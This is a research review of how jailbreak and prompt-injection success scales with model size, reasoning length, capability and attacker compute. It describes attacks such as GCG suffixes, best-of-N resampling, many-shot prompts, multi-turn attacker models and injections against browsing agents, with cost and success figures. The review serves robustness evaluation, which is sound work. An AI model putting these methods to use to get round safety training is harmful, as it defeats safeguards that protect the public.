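Tan and colleagues ran GCG for 200 steps with 100 candidates per step on all three models. That is 20,000 candidates, about 8% of the 256,000 in Zou and colleagues' original settings. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the search small to limit computation. A short search can show that one model breaks sooner than another, but not that the second would resist a longer search.

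The Gemma 3 test has the same weakness. Cakar and colleagues had found that 2,000-step runs gave more consistent results than 500-step runs on Llama 2, but they used 500 steps on Gemma. They acknowledge that the larger models resisted under settings limited by their compute, and that an attacker could use longer suffixes and runs. The 0% success rate on the 12-billion-parameter model therefore shows that it is harder to break quickly with Soft-GCG, which could still be useful protection.

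### Are larger models' loss surfaces rougher?

Tan and colleagues suggest that GCG fails on larger models because their loss landscapes are probably more complex, with more shallow pits. Each point on such a landscape is a possible suffix, and its height is the loss. If the landscape is full of shallow pits, GCG will get stuck in one before it reaches a suffix that works.

They didn't measure the landscapes, and their results fit other explanations equally well. OpenAI's safety training could have left fewer suffixes that work. The target opening may also suit GPT-OSS-20B badly, since "Sure" is an unnatural start for a model that normally reasons first. *Claudini* attacked a safeguard model from the same family using a target that included the control tokens that end the reasoning immediately.

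A proper test would compare several sizes of model from one family after the same number of steps, using a harmless target so that safety training played no part. The closest available evidence is the random-token task in *Claudini*. The losses below are averages for three search methods on five models, each with the same amount of compute. A lower loss means the search came closer to its target.

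| Model | GCG, published settings | GCG, tuned | Agent-designed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 0.72 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 4.17 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 0.40 |

GCG reached its lowest loss on the smallest model, as the explanation predicts. But the same amount of compute also allows several times as many steps on a model with two billion parameters as on one with seven or eight billion. Losses vary widely among the other four models, even though they are similar in size. With the published settings, GCG's loss on Qwen-2.5-7B was nearly twice its loss on Llama-2-7B.

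The agent-designed method did best on Llama-3-8B, the largest model judging by the models' names. It also cut the loss on Qwen-2.5-7B from 5.32 to 0.72, but did worse than tuned GCG on Llama-2-7B. A loss landscape that is hard for one search method may be easy for another, so GCG's failure on a model is weak evidence that the landscape is rough.

These models cover a narrow range of sizes, but HarmBench covers a wider one. If the landscape became steadily rougher up to 70 billion parameters, GCG should have succeeded less often against the largest Llama 2 model than against the smallest, but it succeeded on about 35% of standard requests to each. Weaker safety training on the largest model could have offset a rougher landscape, but there is no evidence that it did. For now, the explanation is a guess about one model rather than an established effect of size.

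### The studies side by side

Nearly all the evidence that size helps against automated attacks comes from models with 20 billion parameters or fewer, and much of it from models with one billion or fewer. The two comparisons that reach 70 billion found no benefit, except against universal suffixes on Llama 2. The reason may be that very small models are bad at refusing, and growth fixes that without adding much resistance to a thorough search. The sharp drop between the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 is harder to explain this way, because a model with four billion parameters should be able to refuse competently. A longer attack on the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions, with a reliable judge and a baseline for each size, would directly test whether that drop is real.

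| Study | Parameters | What varied besides size | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues, human testers | 2.7 to 52 billion | Size of the preference model used in training | Harder to break by the preference model's scores, no clear trend by human ratings |
| Mazeika and colleagues, GCG within families | 7 to 70 billion | Possibly details of training | No trend with separate suffixes, mixed results with universal ones |
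| Howe and colleagues, Qwen2.5 chat models | 0.5 to 14 billion | Possibly safety training | Harder to break |
| Tan and colleagues, GCG | 0.5, 1 and 20 billion | Developer, data, architecture, safety training and reasoning | Harder to break on AdvBench, but no clear difference between the two small models on code |
| Cakar and colleagues, Soft-GCG on Gemma 3 | 0.27 to 12 billion | Coherence of the smallest model, possibly safety training | Harder to break by refusal phrases |
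| *Claudini*, prompt injection on Meta-SecAlign | 8 and 70 billion | Attack compute, though the number of steps was similar | No benefit |

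## How does success grow with the attacker's effort?

An attack's success rate depends on the attacker's effort as well as the model. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both a success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as much effort to break. Security engineers usually consider the effort needed to break a system, which they call its work factor. Several studies from 2026 try to measure this for language models.

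### What a search costs

Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2NL$$

FLOPs, or two per parameter per token. With its published settings, GCG tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps. If the request and suffix together come to 100 tokens, these tests on a model with 8 billion parameters cost

$$500 \times 512 \times 2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 100 \approx 4.1 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOPs}$$

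On a model with 70 billion parameters, the forward passes take $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ floating-point operations. The gradients add less than 1%, because GCG needs only one backward pass per step, and a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass.

The computation needed for 500 steps on the smaller model is enough for only 57 on the larger one. Comparing the models at equal numbers of steps is therefore better for testing whether a larger model is harder to fool, while comparing them at equal computation is more relevant to an attacker with limited hardware.

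The extra computation needed to attack the larger model is unlikely to stop a serious attacker. On a processor that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per second, the search would take 17 minutes for the smaller model and two and a half hours for the larger one.

### Ten attempts at each request

Ehghaghi and colleagues plotted the share of requests on which an attack succeeded against the average computation spent per request. They used GCG, PAIR, and a low-compute attack called JailBroken, which picks at random from eight handwritten templates such as role-play. Each attack had up to ten attempts at each of HarmBench's 200 standard requests, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged the replies. In the results below, a TFLOP is $10^{12}$ FLOPs, and the last two columns give the average computation per request by the time an attack had succeeded on half of them.

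| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Template success | TFLOPs to 50%, GCG | TFLOPs to 50%, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 8B, base model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 59 | 9 |
| Tulu3 8B, after imitating example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% | not reached | 52 |
| Tulu3 8B, after preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% | 521 | 41 |
| Tulu3 8B, after further reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% | 504 | 26 |
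| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 20 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81% | 97% | 98% | 174 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 97% | 94% | 400 | 23 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 98% | 86% | not reached | 21 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% | 189 | 25 |

The four Tulu3 models are successive training stages of one model, so size can't explain the differences between them. Training on example answers gave most of the protection, and the later stages lost some of it. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that preference training may overfit to data with few attacks. The last stage rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, which may make careful refusals less of a priority. They didn't test either explanation.

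Extra safety training on Qwen3 4B made PAIR less successful but nearly doubled GCG's success rate. The training used adversarial prompts in natural language, and GCG's strings are probably too different for it to cover. With the template attack, the computation needed to reach 50% success varied about fivefold between categories of harm, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least.

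GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach a 50% success rate on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest. But the largest has about 15 times as many parameters, so most of that increase comes from running a bigger model. The drop in GCG's success rate from 99% on the smallest to 73% on the largest is better evidence of resistance, because GCG ran for the same number of steps on both. Some of that drop may come from the smallest model's tendency to answer harmful requests without any attack. Larger models were barely more resistant to the templates than smaller ones.

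Ten steps with 128 candidates each make only 1,280 tests, 0.5% of GCG's original limit, so these results cover only the beginning of a search. The absolute compute figures are also doubtful. By the paper's own formula, an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads about 2,000 tokens uses about 32 TFLOPs per reply, but several of the reported totals are lower.

### Readable prompts are cheaper

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four kinds of attack by the FLOPs they use: optimised strings, prompts that a language model refines, repeated sampling, and genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine prompts. They fitted each attack's progress with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. A common way to write one is

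$$S(C) = S_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-C/C_0}\right)$$

where $S$ is the success score, $C$ the computation spent, $S_{\max}$ the ceiling and $C_0$ the amount of computation that takes the attack 63% of the way there. Suppose the ceiling is 0.8 and $C_0$ is 100 TFLOPs (both invented). The attack scores 0.51 after 100 TFLOPs, 0.69 after 200 and 0.795 after 500. Beyond that, the attacker would do better to switch methods than to keep going.

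Prompt-based attacks tended to achieve the most success for a given amount of computation. To find out why, Wang and colleagues started different attacks from the same prompt and compared the next change each one made. A language model's rewrites improved the prompt more effectively than the optimisers' changes did. The prompt-based attacks were also harder to notice. The computation finding agrees with Ehghaghi and colleagues' results on Qwen2.5 7B, where GCG needed about 17 times as much computation as the templates to reach 50% success.

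Optimised strings can still take little compute per attack if the attacker reuses them. Searching for a universal suffix on 25 requests takes up to 25 times as much compute as searching on one, or about $10^{19}$ FLOPs on an 8-billion-parameter model. If people use the suffix a million times, the search averages 10 TFLOPs per use, about as much as generating a few replies.

More searching doesn't always help, though. When Ehghaghi and colleagues transferred suffixes to Qwen3-8B, success rose quickly over the first few steps on the source model and then levelled off at 15%, so extra computation on that source model wouldn't have helped an attacker much.

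### Asking again

Attackers can also send many versions of a request until one works. In 2024, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* tested this with trivial changes such as random capitals and shuffled text. With 10,000 versions of each request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models.

If each attempt independently has probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

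$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of working, at least one of 100 attempts will work 99.4% of the time. Real success rates usually grow much more slowly because the chance varies between requests. A few requests work almost immediately, and the rest have very small chances.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of chances across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $k$, the share of requests that remain unbroken is then approximately

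$$\text{failure}(k) \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. This is a power law: each tenfold increase in attempts divides the failures by the same factor, $10^{\alpha}$. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have tiny chances, so progress is slow.

In an invented example with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 4.75$, the average chance is still 5%, but half the requests have a chance below 1%, and about 16% have a chance below one in 10,000. The last column below adds an independent 1% chance per attempt for every request, as a strong adversarial string might.

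| Attempts per request | Every request has a 5% chance | Chances vary, with an average of 5% | Same variation, plus 1% for every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% | 33% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 55% | 83% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 74% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 86% | over 99.99% |

To break 99% of requests, the attacker needs 90 attempts per request in the first case and over 400 million in the second. The additional 1% hardly affects a single attempt, but it removes the nearly unbreakable requests that slow the attacker down later.

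Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found both kinds of growth in experiments on Llama and OLMo models. Without an adversarial string, success grew slowly, roughly as a power law. With strings from GCG or another search method, AutoDAN, it could grow much faster. (They call adding the string "prompt injection", although the user is the attacker.) Their formula for the failures that remain after $k$ samples is

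$$\text{failure}(k) \approx C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

The exponent $\nu$ has the same role as $\alpha$ above, and $\mu$ depends on the most resistant requests. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and only the power law remains. If every request has at least some minimum chance of success, $\mu$ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. In the invented example, the extra 1% makes $\mu$ about 0.01.

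A string therefore doesn't have to work reliably to be dangerous. A suffix that succeeds on 1% of replies looks like a failure in a test that samples one reply per request, but it's enough for an attacker who can sample a thousand.

The fast growth was clear on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but success on a commercial model that Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo 4.5 still followed a power law under attack. They attribute this to the attack's strength relative to the model's safety training. But GCG can't optimise a string directly on a closed model, so the string may have been poorly suited to this one, as with other failed transfers.

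### Does the exponential come from the model or the benchmark?

*Escaping Alignment* disputes both growth laws. Its main experiments added random noise to the embeddings of AdvBench requests, up to 10,000 times per request, and sampled a reply each time. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the exponent of the supposed power law was about 0.1 at two attempts and above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. A constant exponent fitted to the early attempts would underestimate how quickly the attack succeeds on the remaining requests.

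Growth did eventually look exponential, but the paper attributes this to the limited number of requests. Once an attack has broken nearly all of them, its failure rate depends only on the hardest request. If each attempt has the same fixed chance of breaking that request, the probability that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. In tests on random subsets of the requests, the exponential phase began later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

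This doesn't refute Halder and colleagues' result for strong strings, because *Escaping Alignment* used random noise in its experiments and excludes step-by-step searches such as GCG from its theory. But a GCG string could produce the same pattern on a small benchmark without giving every possible request a minimum chance of success. Repeating Halder and colleagues' experiment with increasingly large sets of requests would distinguish between the two explanations.

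### Forecasting from a few attempts

Testing a model 10,000 times per request is expensive, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer attempts. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error below two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM beat random text changes on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

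Forecasts over longer ranges depend more on the assumed distribution, so a model that fits the first 100 attempts well can still forecast poorly. *Escaping Alignment* replaces the Beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely resistant requests. Its forecasts of the failure rate at up to 10,000 attempts, made from 100 attempts, were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one Qwen model and 1.9 on another.

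The first hundred attempts provide very little information about the hardest requests. If they all fail on a request, the chance of success per attempt could be anywhere from zero to about 3%. At 3%, another hundred attempts would probably include a success, but at one in a million, the attacker would need about a million attempts on average.

Judging errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless reply in 1,000 as a success, a model that never complies has a 63% chance of being counted as broken after 1,000 attempts, and almost certainly will be after 10,000. *Escaping Alignment* has this problem. When people checked a sample of replies from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without seeing the judges' labels, they considered only 14% of the main judge's flags harmful, compared with 79% of the stricter HarmBench judge's flags. The forecasts still worked with the stricter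 judge, but the original success rates mostly measured replies that people wouldn't call harmful.

### Attempts that learn from failure

In repeated sampling, each attempt is independent of the others. Attackers who study the replies and revise their prompts can do much better. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested prompt injections on seven web-browsing agents, with 1,024 tasks and up to 64 attempts per task. The original injections worked on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, and after revision they worked on 31% to 95%.

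Repetition alone can't explain these gains. The original injections worked on 0.49% of tasks against the agent using GPT-5.5. If every task had the same chance, at least one of 64 independent attempts would succeed on 27% of tasks, and if the chances varied, the rate would be lower. The measured rate was 65%, so the revisions must have improved the injections, and a forecast based on repeating the original attack would have missed more than half of the successes.

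Testing only the original injections would also have ranked the agents wrongly. Those injections worked about four times as often on Sonnet 5 as on GPT-5.5, but after revision they worked on 31% of tasks for Sonnet 5, less than half the rate for GPT-5.5.

The quality of the search matters as well as the number of queries. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November 2026 study, found that an older adaptive attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and giving it more turns didn't seem to help. The study's own method broke 6 with at most 25 queries to the target. In the study's main tests, the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the full budget.

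### One attacker with a large budget

Most users never attack a model, and many attackers give up after a few attempts. Success rates at one or ten attempts measure the risk from these people fairly well, but they are a poor measure of the risk from the rare attacker who can make 10,000 attempts. In the invented example with varying chances, the success rate for such an attacker rises from 5% to 86%.

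Such an attacker usually wants one particular answer, so the average over a benchmark may be misleading even at the right budget. If each attempt at that answer has a 1% chance of success, they need about 100 attempts on average. If the chance is one in a million, even a large budget may not be enough. Wang and colleagues found misinformation easier to elicit than other kinds of harm, so a benchmark with many misinformation requests could make a model look weaker than it is on the most dangerous subjects.

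*Escaping Alignment* concludes that, of two models with the same average resistance, the one whose resistance varies more between requests complies with the easiest requests sooner but still refuses more of the hardest ones after very many attempts. This would be useful to a developer if the requests the model resists most were also the most harmful, which depends on what the developer chooses to protect.

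The price of jailbreaking a model gives a rough idea of which attackers it can deter. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

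The average cost of a successful attack can leave out much of what an attacker spends. In *SecPO* (2026), a defence against prompt injection raised this average from $5.92 to $34.90 on Qwen3.6-27B. The average excludes failed attacks, which became much more common because the defence cut success rates about tenfold. An attacker who also pays for failed attacks would face a much larger increase.

These figures also apply only to the attacks that researchers tried. A faster attack can make a forecast wrong even when success rises smoothly with extra computation, as it did for the classifiers that Howe and colleagues tested. For example, a curve fitted to GCG in 2023 would not have predicted the much faster Soft-GCG.

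## Are more capable models, and models that reason longer, harder to break?

A model can become more capable by having more parameters or by being trained to work through a problem before answering. A model trained in the second way, called a reasoning model, writes a chain of thought before its reply. Longer reasoning uses more computation per answer but doesn't change the weights, so researchers can vary this kind of capability while keeping size and training fixed. When they compare models of different sizes, they can rarely keep training fixed.

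### Why the opening words might matter less

GCG works because a model that has written "Sure, here is" usually continues with an answer. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought between the attacker's string and the reply. Even if the string makes the first words of the reasoning compliant, the model then writes perhaps hundreds more tokens, in which it can still recognise a forbidden request and refuse.

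The extra text also makes the search harder. Suppose a suffix makes every token of a chosen text 99% likely (an invented figure). An opening of ten tokens would then be 90% likely, but a chain of thought of 300 tokens would be only 5% likely. Any reasoning that ends in compliance would work for the attacker, but GCG's loss can only score a fixed text. Geisler and colleagues' objective scores whole replies, so it would suit a reasoning model better, although the program would have to generate the reasoning each time.

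### More reasoning, fewer wrong sums

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist adversarial attacks. They varied the amount of reasoning effort they asked for and didn't train the models against the attacks.

Many of the tests used maths problems, from simple sums to the harder MATH benchmark. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Success is easy to check, but getting a model to give a wrong answer is quite different from getting it to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

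One attack filled the prompt with examples of problems answered the way the attacker wanted. In another, a language model wrote an attack, received a description of how the target had responded, and tried again up to 25 times. Both attacks succeeded more often as the attacker put in more effort, but at any fixed level of effort, their success rate fell towards zero as the target reasoned for longer.

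In one case, the prompt contained 22 examples with the answer 42, and the model considered following the pattern in its chain of thought. It then reasoned that the examples were inside the block it had to ignore, and multiplied 66 by 53 correctly.

More reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first. When the attacker wanted the model to answer with seven times the correct value, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, probably because the model couldn't yet follow the attacker's pattern.

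The researchers also hid instructions in web pages that the model had to read to answer a question. The attacks' success rate fell to zero in most settings when the model reasoned longer. In tests with altered images, accuracy rose with more reasoning, but it also rose on the unaltered images, so part of the gain came from better image recognition.

### Harmful requests

For harmful requests, the results depended on the attack. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the worst tenth of the replies to each request. Against these jailbreaks, robustness increased almost steadily with longer reasoning.

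When an attacker model could reword the requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to how attacks were scored. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, and the target then answered a question that its policy may have allowed. The judge still counted this as a success because it compared the answer with the original request. Longer reasoning can help a model apply its policy, but it can't fill gaps in that policy.

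Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They found 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

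The highest reasoning level doubled the work needed to find a successful prompt, but testers still found all 20. Beyond the third level, extra reasoning gave almost no further protection against prompts found elsewhere.

### The closest test to a suffix attack

Zaremba and colleagues optimised "soft tokens" instead of running GCG. Soft tokens are embeddings that an attacker adjusts directly with gradients, and they can take any value, whereas a suffix can only use the embeddings of real tokens.

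For each training problem $x$, they sampled a chain of thought $r$ from the model and attached the attacker's answer $a_x$. They then looked for the soft tokens $e$ that made this combination most likely:

$$\max_{e} \sum_{(x,r)} \log p(r, a_x \mid x, e)$$

The researchers tested the soft tokens on new problems and let the model write its own reasoning. During the search, the embeddings grew to over 1,000 times the length of ordinary ones, so the researchers also ran a version that limited the embeddings' length.

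More reasoning helped the model resist attacks on nearly every task. It helped least when the problem was fairly hard and the attacker's goal was fairly easy. Attacks with enough soft tokens still worked well at the highest levels of reasoning tested, even with the limit on length.

This is encouraging evidence about suffixes, because an attacker who can choose only real tokens has less power than one who can choose any embedding. But the soft tokens had to work on many problems, while GCG can optimise a separate suffix for each request. The length limit also made the optimisation harder, so a better search might have succeeded more often. And since the targets were wrong sums, the test can't show whether reasoning protects refusals equally well.

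### Attacks on the reasoning itself

An attacker can try to stop a model from reasoning, which Zaremba and colleagues call a "think less" attack. They tested a prompt that human testers had found, combined with 64 examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. This sharply reduced o1-mini's reasoning and made attacks on it more successful, but it affected the larger o1-preview much less. Developers can watch for unusually short reasoning, which makes this attack easier to detect.

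An attacker with access to the weights can also use a gradient search to find a suffix that makes the model skip its reasoning. The attacks on an OpenAI safeguard model in *Claudini* used a target that ended the reasoning immediately, and some of them succeeded.

At all but the lowest level of requested effort, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops and that attackers could cause this deliberately, an attack they call "nerd sniping". But a confusing prompt could cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the wrong answer.

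Tan and colleagues argue that reasoning can be bypassed or even exploited in coding requests. Their evidence is that GCG succeeded more often against GPT-OSS-20B on code requests than on AdvBench requests. But the same was true of Llama-3.2-1B, which doesn't reason before answering, so code requests may be easier to get past a model's safety training whether or not it reasons.

### When the attacker is another model

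Attacks in ordinary language depend on the attacker's skill, so a more capable target might be harder to persuade. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this on over 600 attacker-target pairs in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They fine-tuned 22 open models to remove their refusals, then had them attack 29 targets using PAIR, TAP and two other methods that produce readable prompts. They allowed each attack up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests and kept the best attack for each pair.

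They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If the attacker's score is $a$ and the target's is $t$, both between 0 and 1, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Their median fit for the success rate $S$ is

$$\log\frac{S}{1-S} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

The formula predicts that an attacker as capable as its target would succeed on about 31% of requests. The best attackers in the study scored about 0.62 on capability. Against a target that scores 0.85, their predicted success rate is 5%, and if the two models swapped roles, the predicted rate would be 80%. The curve for one open family, Qwen2.5, also predicted the results for closed reasoning models quite well, although those models were not used to fit it.

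Capability may not be the only reason more capable models are harder to break. They also tend to be newer, so their developers have had more time to improve safety training. Developers rarely publish how much they spend on this training, so Panfilov and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from that of capability. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their capability scores would predict, which the researchers attribute to especially heavy safety training. Later Llama releases followed the general trend.

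The curve shouldn't be applied to GCG, which uses the target's own gradients and doesn't depend on an attacker's ability to understand or persuade the target. Panfilov and colleagues didn't test any gradient attacks, and they note that these usually work better than attacks written by language models. Three of their four outliers are the Llama 2 chat models, which resisted even much more capable attackers, yet I-GCG broke Llama-2-7B-Chat on every test request.

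An attacker's capability still matters when AI agents design the search, as in *Claudini*. Its agents were far more capable than the open models they attacked, so its results don't show whether a weaker agent could design a search that breaks a stronger model.

### Long conversations with very large models

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested ten models, most of them mixtures of experts, with up to a trillion parameters. In TEMPEST, an attacker model holds several conversations with the target at once, drops the unpromising ones and changes its strategy when it meets resistance. Young used 100 harmful requests per model, with DeepSeek V3.1 as both attacker and main judge.

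| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 12 billion | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 73% |
| MiniMax M2 | 230 billion | 10 billion | 55% |
| GLM-4.6 | 357 billion | 32 billion | 99% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 99% |
| Cogito 2.1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 96% |
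| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 100% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 97% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 42% |

Young found no significant correlation between model size and attack success. The paper gives the correlation as −0.12, once for nine models without Kimi K2 Thinking and once for all ten. With so few models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.65 to be statistically significant. Six of the success rates are also too close to 100% to show differences in robustness. The models also come from eight developers, so differences in safety training could hide a moderate effect of size.

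The two GPT-OSS models are a better comparison because they come from the same developer. The larger has over five times as many parameters, but the attack success rate against it was only five percentage points lower, which could be due to chance.

Reasoning seemed to matter much more. TEMPEST succeeded on 97% of requests to Kimi K2 and 42% to Kimi K2 Thinking. The thinking version is a separate release, and its additional training may explain some of the difference, although Young treats the comparison as a test of reasoning alone. Earlier studies that Young reviews have conflicting results on whether reasoning helps. One attack, H-CoT, cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2% by hijacking the model's visible reasoning.

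These results also show that a model can resist one kind of attack and still be vulnerable to another. Cakar and colleagues' Soft-GCG never succeeded on Gemma 3 12B, but TEMPEST broke it on every request, usually in the first turn. GCG rarely succeeded on GPT-OSS-20B, while TEMPEST reached 78% on a different set of requests. Although the string searches were short, their low success rates are not evidence that the models are generally hard to jailbreak.

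### Learning the attacker's examples

Some attacks exploit a model's capabilities directly. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) filled prompts with invented conversations in which an assistant answered harmful questions. On Claude 2.0, five of these conversations had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. The model learned from them just as it can learn a harmless task from examples in its prompt.

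If $n$ is the number of examples, the average negative log probability of a harmful reply followed a power law:

$$\text{loss}(n) = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The exponent $\alpha$ measures how quickly the model learns, and $K$ is the level at which the loss flattens out. In tests on Claude 2.0-family models of different sizes, larger models tended to have larger exponents and so needed fewer examples. As a hypothetical example, suppose $C$ is 8 and $K$ is 0. The loss falls to 1 after 1,024 examples if the exponent is 0.3, but after only 64 if it is 0.5.

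Ordinary safety training reduced the chance of success when the prompt contained no examples, but it didn't reduce the exponent, so a long enough prompt could still succeed. This weakness would be hard to remove without also making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples. Zaremba and colleagues used the same kind of attack on their maths problems, and longer reasoning protected the model there.

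GCG suffixes may not depend on learning from examples in the prompt. Anil and colleagues tested a suffix in prompts of different lengths, adding it to every example. It greatly raised the chance of a harmful reply when there were no examples, but had a much smaller effect in longer prompts. They suspect that the suffix worked only at certain positions in the text. Their result on model size therefore can't be applied to optimised suffixes.

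### Tests on the leading models of 2026

Developers test their leading models mostly with human attackers and with language models that revise their own attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, describes both kinds of test. In one, an attacker model with reduced safety training could send Fable 5.1 up to 400 messages and return to an earlier point in the conversation after being blocked. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

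Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on cyberattack tasks and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker called Shade, which got useful information for two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Anthropic doesn't describe either test as a gradient search. Both tests included the model's safety filters, so they don't show how well the model resists attacks by itself.

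Without those filters or a system prompt, Fable 5.1 handled 94.7% of ordinary harmful requests safely, compared with 96.7% for the less capable Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1 trailed Opus 5 by a similar margin, which Anthropic attributes mostly to questions about illegal drugs. In those answers, Fable 5.1 often discouraged drug use but still gave practical details. These requests contained no jailbreak, but the results show that greater capability doesn't guarantee better refusals.

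Anthropic's prompt injection tests ranked the models differently depending on the attack. One benchmark used 1,804 injections that people had written in competitions and that worked on many models. With 15 attempts, attackers had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, compared with 4.8% against Opus 5. In coding tasks, Gray Swan instead trained Shade on earlier Claude models and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Without Anthropic's additional injection detectors, the results were:

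| Model | Reasoning | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | On | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | On | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | On | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 3.61% | 29 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 0.30% | 7 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.15% | 4 of 40 |

Sonnet 5 was by far the hardest model to break, and reasoning made little difference for the two models that Gray Swan tested with and without it. But Shade, the attacker used in these tests, was trained against older Claude models, so its success also depends on how closely each new model resembles them. As with transferred suffixes, the low success rate against Sonnet 5 doesn't prove that the model would resist an attacker trained against it directly.

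OpenAI reports that in its own tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new training techniques for robustness, so the improvement isn't evidence that capability alone helps. OpenAI also cites jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders.

Comparisons between companies point to differences in safeguards too. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models under identical conditions varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest below an estimated $14,000. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* reports that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break, while others' took five hours.

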